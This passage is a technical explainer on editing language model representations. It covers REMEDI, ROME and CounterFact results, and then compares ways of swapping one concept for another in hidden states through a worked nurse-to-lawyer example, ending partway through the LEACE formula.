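Averages, classifiers and linear relational concepts all need new examples for each occupation to be inserted. In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) relaxed that requirement with a method they call REMEDI, short for representation mediation. They trained one editor on a few thousand examples. It can then convert a short description, such as "is a lawyer", into a vector to add to the hidden state at a name in the prompt. When they edited people's occupations this way, editing beat prompting. The result holds for the model and prompts they used, but they trained the editor and didn't tune the prompt.

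### From a sentence to a vector

Suppose the subject is Anna and the description is "is a lawyer". The language model first reads the description, and REMEDI averages the hidden states of its tokens into one vector, $h_{\text{attr}}$. It multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$, adds a constant vector $b$, and adds the result to the hidden state of the subject token:

$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

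The model then continues computing with $z$ in place of the old state. The edit changes one token's hidden state at one layer, whereas Sakata and colleagues repeated their edit at every layer.

The method uses the matrix $W$ because the raw states of a description are unlikely to work as an edit. Ye and colleagues found that states from text that already shows a behaviour make poor steering vectors, and "is a lawyer" is text of that kind. $W$ has to convert these states into an edit that affects what the model writes about Anna. The hidden states of GPT-J, the main model in the study, have 4,096 dimensions, so $W$ has nearly 17 million adjustable numbers, which allow a lot of freedom in the conversion.

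The vector that REMEDI adds, $W h_{\text{attr}} + b$, does not depend on $h_{\text{entity}}$, so a given description produces the same concept direction for a nurse as for a plumber. The formula has no term that measures or subtracts a source direction such as "nurse". If the edit removes Anna's old job, it does so only because of the values of $W$ and $b$ set in training.

### Three losses

Hernandez, Li and Andreas train $W$ and $b$ by making the edit, letting the model continue the text, and scoring its prediction. The model's own weights stay fixed. Each training example consists of a text with a name in it, a description of the new attribute, and a word that should follow if the edit works. In their illustration, the text is "John went to work at", the description is "plays the oboe" and the right continuation is "the concert hall". They decided against training $W$ as a probe that recognises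 whether a name's hidden state contains an attribute, because a state can contain information that has no influence on the output.

The score is a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. It has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p(\text{new answer}) \;+\; \lambda_1\, p(\text{old answer}) \;+\; \lambda_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The first part rewards a high probability for the new answer. The second penalises any probability left on the old answer, and is the only place the method uses the old fact. The last part, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$, adds up how much the edit changes the model's predictions for the words between the name and the answer. It measures each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Without this penalty, training could settle on a vector that makes the model produce the new answer everywhere.

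To see how the parts of the loss trade off, suppose an edit should make the model complete "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" with "basketball" instead of "soccer". One edit gives "basketball" a probability of 0.7 and "soccer" 0.1, and changes the predictions for the words between the name and the sport by a total of 0.02. With the weights that Hernandez, Li and Andreas used for facts like this one, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, its loss is $-0.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 = -0.4$. A second edit gives "basketball" only 0.6 and "soccer" the same 0.1, but doesn't change the predictions in between. Its loss is $-0.5$, which makes it better under the training objective.

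In the job experiment, they set $\lambda_1$ to zero because they reasoned that the model has no prior information about a person identified only as "Anita", and so no old fact to suppress. The experiment therefore tests how well REMEDI inserts an occupation, not how well it replaces one.

Adding a vector could suppress an old fact without subtracting it in at least two ways. Training may shape $W$ so that the vector for "plays basketball" also makes other sports less likely, or the vector may be large enough to outweigh the rest of the state. The second seems to explain at least part of the effect. When REMEDI rewrote facts about well-known subjects, the added vector was substantially longer than the state it was added to, and the edited state was sometimes more than twice as long as the original. That implies a relative edit size above 1, compared with 0.14 per layer in the earlier example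 with a steering strength of 0.1.

Layer normalization rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so if an edit doubles the length of a state, the state's original contents reach the next layer at about half their former strength. Hernandez, Li and Andreas suggest that large vectors have another benefit, which is that they attract the attention of later tokens. They also caution that an edited state may not be abnormal for the model, since the natural length of a name's state varies widely. It averaged over 1,500 in the job data and under 100 in the data on well-known subjects. The added vectors were much smaller relative to the states in the job data than in the data on well-known subjects.

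To choose a layer, they trained a separate editor for every layer of GPT-J and compared the results on 1,000 held-out examples. Early layers were consistently better for well-known subjects, so they chose layer 1. They think the edit has to come early to override what the model learned in training. For jobs, early and middle layers worked about equally well, and they used layer 12.

### Jobs from short biographies

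The people in the job experiment come from a dataset of about 397,000 short professional biographies from the internet. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues compiled it for *Bias in Bios* (2019), which studied gender bias in software that classifies occupations. None of the people are famous, and each biography has an occupation label. Hernandez, Li and Andreas cut each biography to a single sentence. They skipped the opening sentence, which often states the job, and replaced the full name with the first name.

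GPT-J then received the sentence, followed by a prompt such as "Anita has the occupation of". An answer counted as correct if the true occupation was the most probable of 28 candidates. This is stricter than checking whether the new answer is more probable than one old answer, but more lenient than requiring it to be the most probable in the model's whole vocabulary. They trained the editor on 5,000 people and tested it on another 5,000.

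REMEDI made its vector from the biographical sentence itself, not from the description "is a lawyer", so the edit contained no information about the person that wasn't already in the prompt.

| Text given to GPT-J | No edit | REMEDI |
|---|---|---|
| Biographical sentence and prompt | 55% | 71% |
| Prompt only | 5% | 66% |

The 5% is close to guessing, as expected when the model has only a first name. GPT-J named the occupation more often when the sentence was supplied as a vector at the person's name (66%) than when the prompt contained the full sentence (55%). The edits also raised the study's fluency score, which drops when a text repeats itself. The increase was slight with the biography in the prompt and clearer without it.

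One of their examples, which is close to Anna's case, uses a sentence about Anita, whose legal office serves the lower Eastern Shore, including two counties in Virginia. Given that sentence, the unedited GPT-J described her as a "Licensed Practical Nurse" who had been practising law for over 30 years. With the edit and without the sentence, it called her an attorney and a member of the American, Texas and Dallas bar associations, so the output reflected her profession but not her location.

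The edit worked less well in other examples. The model described Mason, a dental school graduate, as an attorney. It described Ronald, who writes about Union soldiers in the American Civil War, as a professor of psychology, which matched his occupation label, "professor", but gave the wrong subject.

The job experiment's biggest limitation for concept swapping is that its edits always agree with the text. For example, Anita's biography mentions a legal office, and the edit makes her a lawyer. A concept swap would have to make Anna a lawyer even though her prompt mentions a ward, and later layers can still use that word as evidence against the edit.

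The editor may have delivered the biography more effectively, but the 16-point gain also reflects what it learned from 5,000 labelled people about how sentences like these map onto 28 particular job titles. Hernandez, Li and Andreas note that GPT-J might prefer a synonym of the listed title, which makes its 55% a lower bound. The editor had seen the listed titles in training, so it should have been much less likely to choose a synonym. It could also have learned which titles are common in the data.

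REMEDI could also have learned associations with gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that classifiers trained on these biographies recognise an occupation at different rates for men and women, and that these differences correlate with the existing gender imbalance in each occupation. Some bias remained even after they removed names and pronouns. REMEDI averages over the whole sentence, including any "she", so its vector for a nurse might also push the model towards "woman".

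### Overwriting what the model already believes

The second experiment does involve replacement, and uses the CounterFact dataset from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false alternative to which the model initially assigns a low probability, such as that Megan Rapinoe plays basketball. The records also include rephrased prompts, and prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the original answer is correct and should not change.

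Hernandez, Li and Andreas again trained on 5,000 records and tested on 5,000, this time with all three losses. They ran GPT-J on a sentence that states the new fact and averaged the hidden states of the words after the subject's name. Attention may have copied something about the subject into those later words, so the vector for "basketball player" could be partly specific to Rapinoe. As a prompt baseline, they put the new fact in front of the prompt. They also ran GPT-J on a different subject for which the new fact is true. For example, when the edit placed the headquarters of Versace in London, they used Harrods to see how the model writes about something that really is there.

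Efficacy in the table is a causality score with the lenient criterion, which counts the share of cases in which the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. Consistency is the vocabulary overlap between the model's text and Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new attribute.

| Method (GPT-J) | Efficacy | Neighbours unchanged | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
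| New fact in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 18.9 | 493.2 |
| Different subject | 79.9 | 100.0 | 31.1 | 536.2 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 486.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 381.3 |
| ROME (weight editing) | 100.0 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 620.1 |

REMEDI scored 18 points higher than the prompt on efficacy, and the texts generated with it looked more like texts about subjects with the new attribute. Subjects that truly have the attribute score only 79.9 on efficacy, so an edited state makes GPT-J favour the new answer more reliably than a real example does, perhaps because training optimised for almost exactly this measure.

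The edits also worked for attributes that never appeared in training. Efficacy was 95.5% in the 1,689 cases with new attributes, compared with 99.5% for attributes the editor had seen. This is an advantage over linear relational concepts. The job experiment can't show whether the edits work for unseen occupations, because the 5,000 training biographies almost certainly covered all 28 titles.

The CounterFact results also don't show how well REMEDI changes someone's employer, because Hernandez, Li and Andreas report averages over all relations, with no separate score for employers. Some CounterFact prompts seem to be about employers but aren't. For example, *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reproduces a record in which the soprano Selma Kurz "was employed in" Vienna, and the edit only changes the city where she worked to London.

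### What happens to the rest of the subject

When the prompt stated that Leonhard Euler's field was opera, GPT-J still described him as the most prolific mathematician of the 18th century. After a REMEDI edit, the model called him "a composer of opera", born in Venice and educated in Rome. Hernandez, Li and Andreas see the change to his Swiss origins partly as a good sign, since opera is more closely associated with Italy than with Switzerland. But such a change is a side effect if the goal is to make Anna a lawyer and leave everything else about her the same.

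A score called essence measures such changes. The model completes a sentence like "Leonhard Euler is" before and after the edit, and the score reflects how many distinctive words the two texts share. It was above 40 when the new fact was only in the prompt, and 24.8 with REMEDI. A good edit should lower the score somewhat, because an accurate description of an opera composer shares few words with one of a mathematician. The prompt's score is also higher partly because the prompt sometimes failed to change the model's answer. In about a fifth of cases, GPT-J still gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one, and a text that doesn't reflect the new fact will stay close to the original.

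Still, some edits changed much more than the new fact required. After an edit that made Japan the origin of Wiener schnitzel, GPT-J described it as an anime series. After an edit to the network that broadcast *My Name Is Earl*, it placed the programme in the 1970s. Putting the new fact in the prompt sometimes worked better than editing. Given a prompt stating that the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev worked in psychology, GPT-J called him a Russian psychologist, but after the equivalent edit it called him a philosopher at Berkeley.

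### Comparison with editing the weights

ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced together with CounterFact, changes the model permanently. They had found that MLPs in the middle layers play a decisive part in recalling facts, and that they do so at the subject token. ROME treats one matrix $M$ in such an MLP as a memory. A vector $k$, the key, stands for the subject, and multiplying it by $M$ gives a vector $v$ with information about that subject. To insert a new fact, ROME averages the keys for the subject's name in several short texts to get $k_*$. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and changes the matrix so that $k_*$ leads to $v_*$:

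$$\hat M = M + \frac{(v_* - M k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat M$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and is included so that the edit disturbs the memory's other entries as little as possible. The search for $v_*$ also penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Pierre Curie is a" (or the same phrase with another subject). This penalty, which REMEDI lacks, is a direct attempt to protect what Hernandez, Li and Andreas call essence.

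The name Pierre Curie comes from one of Meng and colleagues' own tests, in effect an occupation swap. They edited GPT-2 XL so that Curie's field was medicine. The model then wrote that he often worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, and in another text credited him with the first vaccine. It still placed an unrelated physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Two older weight-editing methods moved both Curie and Millikan into medicine.

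In the comparison on GPT-J, ROME matched or slightly exceeded REMEDI on efficacy, and its essence score of 27.0 was about the same as REMEDI's. So changing a model's weights, as ROME does, can also lose part of the subject's identity. Unlike REMEDI, ROME doesn't need thousands of training examples, but it has to run a new search for each fact, which takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL.

Hernandez, Li and Andreas report that ROME changes facts about neighbouring subjects about 21% of the time, while REMEDI never does. Both results need qualifying. REMEDI's perfect score follows from the set-up, because nobody applies the edit when the model is answering a question about another subject. That is a practical benefit, but it isn't evidence that the vector itself is precise.

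The 21% probably overstates the errors that ROME causes. ROME's score of 79.1 is nearly identical to the 78.9 that Meng and colleagues report for ROME on GPT-J, so the two studies probably used the same measure. Meng and colleagues measured the share of neighbouring subjects for which the model finds the true answer more probable than the false one, and GPT-J scores only 83.0 before any edit. If the measures are the same, most of the 21% are mistakes that the model was already making, and ROME added about four percentage points.

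The fluency scores are also hard to compare across the two groups of methods. Unedited GPT-J scores 621.8 in Meng and colleagues' tests but 536.2 in the REMEDI study, where it writes about a different subject. The texts were probably generated under different conditions, so ROME's lead on fluency, and perhaps on consistency, may not be meaningful.

### Redefining nouns

Hernandez, Li and Andreas also tested whether an edit changes related features in sensible ways. For example, an olive made of metal should be more likely to be shiny and less likely to be edible. They took 541 everyday concepts and 2,526 features from a psychological dataset in which people had listed the typical features of each concept. They added a feature to a concept that lacked it, either through the prompt or through REMEDI, and measured how the probabilities of other features changed.

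Stating the new feature in the prompt raised the probability of related features by an average of 0.4 percentage points, while REMEDI raised it by 7.1 points. Random, unrelated features changed by only 0.2 points. The correlation between the model's probabilities for related features and how often people had listed the features together was 0.29 after the REMEDI edits, 0.16 with the prompt and 0.11 with neither. For the concept's original features, agreement with people's judgments fell from 0.26 to 0.19. Some of these features became more likely and others less likely, which would be expected if, for example, an olive made of metal is no longer food.

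The training set-up weakens this result as evidence that the edit changes the concept itself rather than priming a particular word. Each training example used one feature as the description and a second feature that often accompanies it as the text to predict. The editor was therefore trained on 5,000 examples to raise the probability of related features, which is also what the test measured. It did so for new combinations, which shows some generalisation. But the model didn't infer without help that metal things are shiny, and the prompt baseline had no comparable training.

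### Using the vectors to read the model

If REMEDI's vectors match the model's own way of storing attributes, they should also work as probes. Hernandez, Li and Andreas tested this by asking which of two attributes, the right one or a wrong alternative, lines up better with the subject's hidden state. They score each attribute by the dot product

$$h_{\text{entity}}^\top (W h_{\text{attr}} + b)$$

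and predict an error if the wrong attribute scores higher. On CounterFact, the correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.26 when GPT-J relied on its training, and 0.24 when the prompt supplied a fact that it might ignore. An editor trained on a GPT-J with random weights managed 0.09 and 0.04, so REMEDI's vectors do pick up something that the model learned. A classifier trained directly on examples of the model's errors reached 0.93 in both cases.

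REMEDI finds vectors that strongly affect the output (98% efficacy) but only loosely resemble what the model normally stores (a correlation of about 0.25), which is the reverse of the problem with probes. Its training objective rewards any vector that produces the right word, so a successful REMEDI edit is weaker evidence about how a model represents "lawyer" than an equally successful edit with a direction that wasn't optimised to produce that word.

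### Does editing beat prompting?

On GPT-J, the editor outperforms a plain prompt by 16 points on jobs and 18 on facts. In both comparisons, the editor had 5,000 training examples, while the prompt was a single untuned sentence. A fairer comparison would have used a prompt with several solved examples, which would at least have shown GPT-J the task format and the job titles on the list.

Such help also raised success rates in later work on CounterFact. In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of prompt, again counting an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. On Llama 3.2 3B, a simple prefix succeeded 55.3% of the time. Adding worked examples of edits and examples of neighbouring facts that should stay the same raised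 this to 78.0%. Training a small separate model on 300 records to choose and order the examples raised it to 92.0%. For rephrased questions, the success rates were 25.7%, 68.0% and 79.0%.

These figures come from different models, so we can't use them to work out what GPT-J would have achieved with a better prompt. But the weakest and strongest prompts are 37 points apart, about twice REMEDI's lead over its own prompt baseline. Better prompts can also change answers about other subjects that should stay the same. The REMEDI study's 100% score for neighbours doesn't reflect this problem, because the study removed the new fact from the prompt before asking about other subjects. When Wang and colleagues tested neighbouring facts with an editing prompt in place, their best method preserved the right answer in only 57.7% of cases.

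The gap is also smaller in a newer model. Hernandez, Li and Andreas repeated the job experiment on Llama-2-13B, which has roughly twice as many weights as GPT-J. With the biography in the prompt, accuracy was 71% without the edit and 72% with it. Llama did as well with the biography alone as GPT-J had done with the edit. This suggests that much of REMEDI's original gain came from making up for GPT-J's poor use of the prompt, and that the edit adds little in a model that uses the prompt better.

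Hernandez, Li and Andreas acknowledge that most of the paper's example prompts work on GPT-4 without any editing. They add that stronger models still ignore parts of their context and get facts wrong, but in subtler ways and with more complicated prompts than the ones the researchers tested.

Such prompts would also be harder to train for. REMEDI needs examples from the same domain, each with a prompt, a subject, an attribute and a target word, and someone has to write or collect them. Training also has to trace the effect of each change to $W$ through the whole language model to its output, which takes a lot of memory. According to the page for REMEDI's code, GPT-NeoX, one of the models it supports, is too big to train with on most single graphics processors.

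## Choosing how to remove the old concept and insert the new one

REMEDI adds one vector and relies on training to make that vector displace the old attribute. Someone who already has separate directions for "nurse" and "lawyer" can remove the old attribute explicitly in several ways. These methods give similar results when a hidden state contains about as much of the old attribute as expected, but differ considerably otherwise.

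Three dimensions are enough to see the differences. Suppose that

$$h = (4, 1, 8) \qquad \text{nurse} = (1, 0, 0) \qquad \text{lawyer} = (0, 1, 0)$$

Anna's state $h$ then contains 4 units of "nurse" and 1 unit of "lawyer". The third number stands for everything else about her, such as her name and ten years of experience. The state has length 9.

### Adding the target only

The simplest edit ignores the source concept and adds some amount $\alpha$ of the target direction $t$:

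$$h' = h + \alpha\, t$$

With $\alpha = 4$, Anna's state becomes (4, 5, 8). It now contains more "lawyer" than "nurse", but all of the "nurse" is still there. The edit works if later layers respond mainly to the larger of the two, or if the addition is so large that the old value has little effect.

Adding enough "lawyer" to hide Anna's old job also hides most of the other information about her in the state. Because of layer normalization, each number's effect depends on its share of the state's total length. Adding 40 units of "lawyer" gives (4, 41, 8), which has a length of about 42. The share of "nurse" falls from 0.44 to 0.10, but the share of the third number falls by the same factor, from 0.89 to 0.19.

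### Subtracting a fixed amount of the source

The swap that Sakata and colleagues and Chanin and colleagues used subtracts as much of the source direction $s$ as it adds of the target:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(t - s)$$

A swap of size 4.5 turns Anna's state into (−0.5, 5.5, 8), which has a negative amount of "nurse". The same swap leaves 2.5 units of "nurse" in a state that began with 7, and −4.5 units in a state that began with none. A negative amount of "nurse" has no clear meaning because "nurse" has no opposite, and the model may rarely have produced states like this in training.

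The fixed swap assumes that all the states it edits contain about the same amount of the source concept, and that the practitioner knows roughly how much. Sakata and colleagues multiply the strength by the length of the state, which doesn't help when two people's states are equally long but contain different amounts of "nurse".

In return, the fixed swap doesn't need to measure anything. A direction that works well for changing a concept may work poorly for measuring it, and an edit that depends on a bad measurement can go wrong.

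### Removing only what is there

An alternative is to measure the source concept first and remove exactly that amount:

$$h' = h - \langle h, s\rangle\, s + \alpha\, t$$

The bracket $\langle h, s\rangle$ is the dot product of the state and the source direction, which is 4 for Anna. Removing the projection gives (0, 1, 8), and adding 4 units of "lawyer" gives (0, 5, 8). Removing the projection takes out however much "nurse" a state has, whether that is 7 units or none.

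The formula requires a source direction of length 1, but a difference of means can have any length. If nurse were (2, 0, 0), the dot product would be 8 and the edit would subtract 16 units, leaving −12. Dividing the direction by its length first prevents this.

The edit also assumes that zero means the concept is absent, which need not be true. Hidden states have an origin, but as Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) point out in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, a neutral text may lie somewhere else. If people with no particular connection to nursing have 1.5 units of "nurse" on average, then an edited Anna with 0 units is further from nursing than they are. One remedy is to remove only the part above the neutral level $m$:

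$$h' = h - (\langle h, s\rangle - m)\, s + \alpha\, t$$

With $m = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 4$, this gives (1.5, 5, 8).

Cyberey and colleagues studied gender bias, where the amount to remove differs from one input to the next. They argue that adding the same vector to every input corrects some too much and others too little, so they scale the edit by each input's projection. They measured bias as the difference between the probabilities of a female and a male answer. Removing the projection reduced this measure in all eight models, for example from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B.

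How well this works depends on the direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary difference-of-means direction reduced bias only from 0.65 to 0.60. A direction computed by giving more weight to strongly gendered examples and subtracting the neutral average reduced it to 0.32. Its projections also matched the model's actual bias more closely, with a correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.84.

### When the two directions overlap

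So far "nurse" and "lawyer" have been at right angles. Suppose instead that lawyer = (0.6, 0.8, 0), perhaps because both are professions with long training and formal qualifications. Removing the projection on "nurse" still gives (0, 1, 8). Adding 4 units of the new lawyer direction then adds (2.4, 3.2, 0), which gives (2.4, 4.2, 8). This puts back 2.4 of the 4 units of "nurse" that the removal took out.

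Reversing the order avoids this. Adding "lawyer" first gives (6.4, 4.2, 8), and then removing the projection on "nurse" gives (0, 4.2, 8). But this also removes part of the lawyer direction, so it isn't obviously better. If real lawyers' states have some projection on "nurse" because the two jobs share features, a state with exactly zero projection is unusual for a lawyer. The 2.4 units are a problem only if the later layers process them as nursing.

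### Copying the amount from another run

All of these edits leave $\alpha$ to the practitioner. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) avoids the choice by running the model on a second version of the text, in which the target concept really is present, and copying the amount from there. Its edit acts along one line $v$, which runs from the source concept to the target:

$$h' = h + \big(\langle h_{\text{target}}, v\rangle - \langle h, v\rangle\big)\, v$$

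Suppose Anna's state is (1, 5, 7) in a version of the story set in a law firm. With perpendicular directions, $v$ is (−1, 1, 0) divided by $\sqrt 2$, and the edit turns (4, 1, 8) into (0.5, 4.5, 8). The difference between "lawyer" and "nurse" is now 4, as in the law firm story, while the third number is still 8, as in the original text.

A concept may also occupy more than one line. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) replaces the part of the state that lies in a small subspace, meaning a set of several directions and their combinations. For Anna, replacing both occupation numbers would give (1, 5, 8). The study used tasks that a model infers from examples in its prompt, and tried to make the model follow a different relation from the one in the examples. Replacing the part in the learned subspace succeeded 58.8% of the time. Using a random subspace with the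 same number of dimensions, or one from an unrelated task, succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, close to the 2.5% baseline. Replacing everything outside the learned subspace had little effect.

Huang and Wang (2026) report in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* that edits to models that process both images and text were generally stronger when a set of directions, rather than a single one, represented each concept. One word's direction may capture only part of what the model uses for a concept.

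Edits copied from another run are useful for testing how a model works, because the experimenter can't produce an effect just by increasing the edit's strength. They are less useful for controlling the model's output, because someone has to write the law firm story to get Anna's state from it, and could then give the model that story directly.

### Exchanging the two concepts by reflection

A reflection swaps the amounts of the two concepts. It needs no second run and no strength. Let $u$ be the difference between the source and target directions, scaled to length 1. Then

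$$h' = h - 2\langle h, u\rangle\, u$$

For Anna, $u = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ and the result is (1, 4, 8), which swaps her original amounts of "nurse" and "lawyer". Subtracting the projection once would give (2.5, 2.5, 8), the halfway point, where the two occupations are equally strong. Subtracting it a second time moves her the same distance again and completes the swap.

Using the nurse direction for $u$ would be a mistake here because it would give (−4, 1, 8), which reverses the nurse component and leaves the lawyer component unchanged. That form of reflection only makes sense for a concept with two opposite ends.

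Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the same idea as an exchange of coordinates. They estimate one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary from the hidden state's average effect on later output. To swap two words, they exchange the state's projections on the two directions and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

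If the directions overlap, exchanging the raw projections doesn't fully exchange the concepts, because each projection includes some of the other concept. With lawyer = (0.6, 0.8, 0), Anna's projections are 4 on "nurse" and 3.2 on "lawyer". Subtracting 0.8 units of the "nurse" direction and adding 0.8 units of the "lawyer" direction gives projections of 3.68 and 3.52, instead of the intended 3.2 and 4.

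*When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?* (2026) solves this with least squares when it swaps "dog" for "cat" in a model that listens to recordings. It finds the combination of the two directions that best reproduces the state. For Anna, this is 3.25 units of "nurse" plus 1.25 of "lawyer". Exchanging those coefficients gives (3.2, 2.6, 8), whose projections are 3.2 and 4, as intended. When both directions have length 1, this exchange is the same as the reflection.

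The drawback of any exchange is that it also replaces the new concept with the old one. The table shows the result of each edit on Anna and on someone who is already a lawyer, again with perpendicular directions.

| Edit | Nurse (4, 1, 8) | Lawyer (1, 4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 4 of the target | (4, 5, 8) | (1, 8, 8) |
| Fixed swap of 4.5 | (−0.5, 5.5, 8) | (−3.5, 8.5, 8) |
| Remove projection, add 4 | (0, 5, 8) | (0, 8, 8) |
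| Reflection | (1, 4, 8) | (4, 1, 8) |

Reflection turns the lawyer into a nurse, while the other edits keep the lawyer concept but exaggerate it. These effects matter if the edit runs on every token, or on people whose occupations the practitioner hasn't checked, but they are harmless if it applies only at Anna's name and she is certainly a nurse.

### A direct comparison on tense and aspect

The cleanest comparison of addition, fixed subtraction and projection removal is in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), which used them to change the tense and aspect of sentences written by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Tense is past, present or future, and aspect distinguishes "she drives", "she is driving", "she has driven" and "she has been driving". Like occupations, both have more than two values.

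The models had three tasks. In the first, they wrote a sentence of their choice. In the second, they saw two sentences, each followed by an exact repetition, and then had to repeat a third. In the third, they saw examples of sentences converted from one tense or aspect to another, and then had to convert a new one. The edit usually contradicted the prompt in the second and third tasks. For example, a model had to repeat "I jumped into the lake" while the edit pushed it towards the future tense.

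Klerings and colleagues edited the last token's hidden state at one layer before the model generated each new token. They tried every layer and a range of strengths, and report the best combination for each operation. Efficacy is the share of outputs that have the intended tense or aspect and are not degenerate. They count an output as degenerate if it lacks a verb or repeats itself too much. To identify tense and aspect, they fed each output back into the unedited model and used classifiers on the model's hidden states.

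When the models could write anything, adding the target changed the tense 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen. For aspect, the rates were 66% and 51%. This task had no source concept to remove, so addition was the only operation tested. In the two tasks with examples, the best result was 73%, for tense in Qwen, and the worst was 18%, for aspect in both models. Whether the edit contradicted the prompt mattered far more than the choice of operation, which suggests that replacement will be harder with Anna's prompt, because it mentions a ward.

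Subtracting a fixed amount of the source as well as adding the target lowered performance by an average of 4% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen, compared with addition alone. It also reduced selectivity, the share of outputs in which the edit succeeded and the other property stayed the same (for example, the tense changed but the aspect didn't). Removing only the projection mostly avoided both losses but did not clearly beat addition alone. Klerings and colleagues conclude that adding the target is enough.

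They suggest that fixed subtraction changes the residual stream too much. Based on the toy example, the excess may come from tokens that carried little of the old tense. They edited every generated token, probably including many of these. Fixed subtraction would push such a token's component along the old tense's direction well below zero, while projection removal would leave the token nearly unchanged.

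It is less clear why removing the source didn't help more. The paper's conclusion attributes this to the directions being nearly perpendicular. But earlier, the paper reasons that if the directions were perpendicular, removing the source should help, because it would take away conflicting information. The paper leaves the question open.

They also found that suitable strengths differ by more than a factor of ten between models. The range was about 5 to 25 for Llama and 100 to 250 for Qwen, and the best value tended to rise with depth. Hidden states are generally longer in Qwen and in later layers, and their projection on the source direction grows with their length. The strength and the amount of the source to subtract that worked in one model or layer are therefore poor guesses for another.

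The researchers worked through a few sentences by hand to see how the position and duration of an edit affected the output. In one case, the prompt asked Llama to repeat "It is snowing", and the edit pushed towards the past tense. Editing at the generated token just before the verb produced "It was snowing". Editing only after the model had begun to write the verb did nothing, and editing the final tokens produced the beginning of a different sentence, "It was a day". Edits to the prompt worked only when the task was repetition and the edit covered all the tokens of the verb. Longer edits and late ones were more likely to change the topic or ruin the text. Every position that worked with fixed subtraction also worked with addition alone.

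Even successful edits often changed more than the grammar. When steered towards the present tense, Llama responded to three different requests for a sentence with "I am a 25-year-old", followed by details of the person's life. The similarity score between steered and unsteered sentences was 0.56 when the model could write anything, 0.69 in the repetition task and 0.77 in the conversion task. Selectivity was below 50% on average even though the directions for tense and aspect were almost perpendicular, so perpendicular directions alone evidently do not prevent side effects.

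### Evidence that removing the source helps

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) later got a different result in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, where they changed a concept that the model has to infer but doesn't write down. For example, a prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the model has to infer that the object is a black hole before answering "event horizon". They removed the direction for the inferred concept, added the direction for another one, and checked whether the answer changed to match the new concept. They did this 2,400 times in each of five models with 8 billion to 70 billion weights.

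A clean swap in their terms means that the new answer is among the model's ten most likely tokens and the old answer is not. These are the averages over the five models, in percent:

| Edit | New answer in top ten | Old answer in top ten | Clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove source and add target | 46.0 | 16.2 | 39.8 |
| Add target only | 40.3 | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| Remove source only | 4.5 | 36.0 | 1.3 |
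| Add a random direction | 3.4 | 93.9 | 1.3 |

Removing the source as well as adding the target raised the rate of clean swaps by 4 to 17 percentage points across all five models. Part of this gain follows from the definition of a clean swap, since removing the source pushes the old answer down the list. But the new answer also reached the top ten more often in every model, by 2 to 8 points. Removal alone suppressed the old answer without putting the right one in its place, much as Deng and colleagues found when they removed China and got Madrid.

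The two studies set the strength differently, which may explain their results. Klerings and colleagues searched for the best strength for each operation, so addition alone could be made strong enough to outweigh the old tense. Gong and colleagues measured how strongly the target concept is present in the hidden states when the model processes the matching prompt, and added an amount based on that. At this more natural strength, the old concept can still compete with the new one, so removing it is more useful.

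The results also conflict less than they seem to, because the harm in the grammar study came from subtracting a fixed amount, whereas Gong and colleagues removed the component that was present. For Anna, a sensible starting point is to remove the projection and then add a moderate amount of "lawyer", since neither study found that this did much damage and one found that it helped.

### Fitting the edit to data

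Each operation so far is an affine map, which multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

$$f(x) = A x + b$$

Projection removal followed by addition, for instance, has $A = I - s s^\top$ and $b = \alpha t$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. One can also state what the edit should achieve and calculate the map that achieves it with the least change, instead of building $A$ and $b$ from two directions. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) do this for concept swaps in *MidSteer*, starting from LEACE, Belrose and colleagues' method for removing a concept.

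LEACE needs a sample of hidden states $X$ and a label $Z$ for each, here 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else. It relies on covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the covariance between each number in the state and the label is zero, nurses and other people have the same average state, and no linear formula can predict the label from the state better than a constant guess, as measured by squared error. LEACE finds the map that meets this condition with the smallest average squared change:

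$$\min_{A,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert AX + b - X\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Cov}(AX + b,\, Z) = 0$$

The solution has a closed form, meaning that one can calculate it directly without a search:

$$A = I - W^{+}(W\Sigma_{XZ})(W\Sigma_{XZ})^{+}W \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[X] - A\,\mathbb{E}[X]$$

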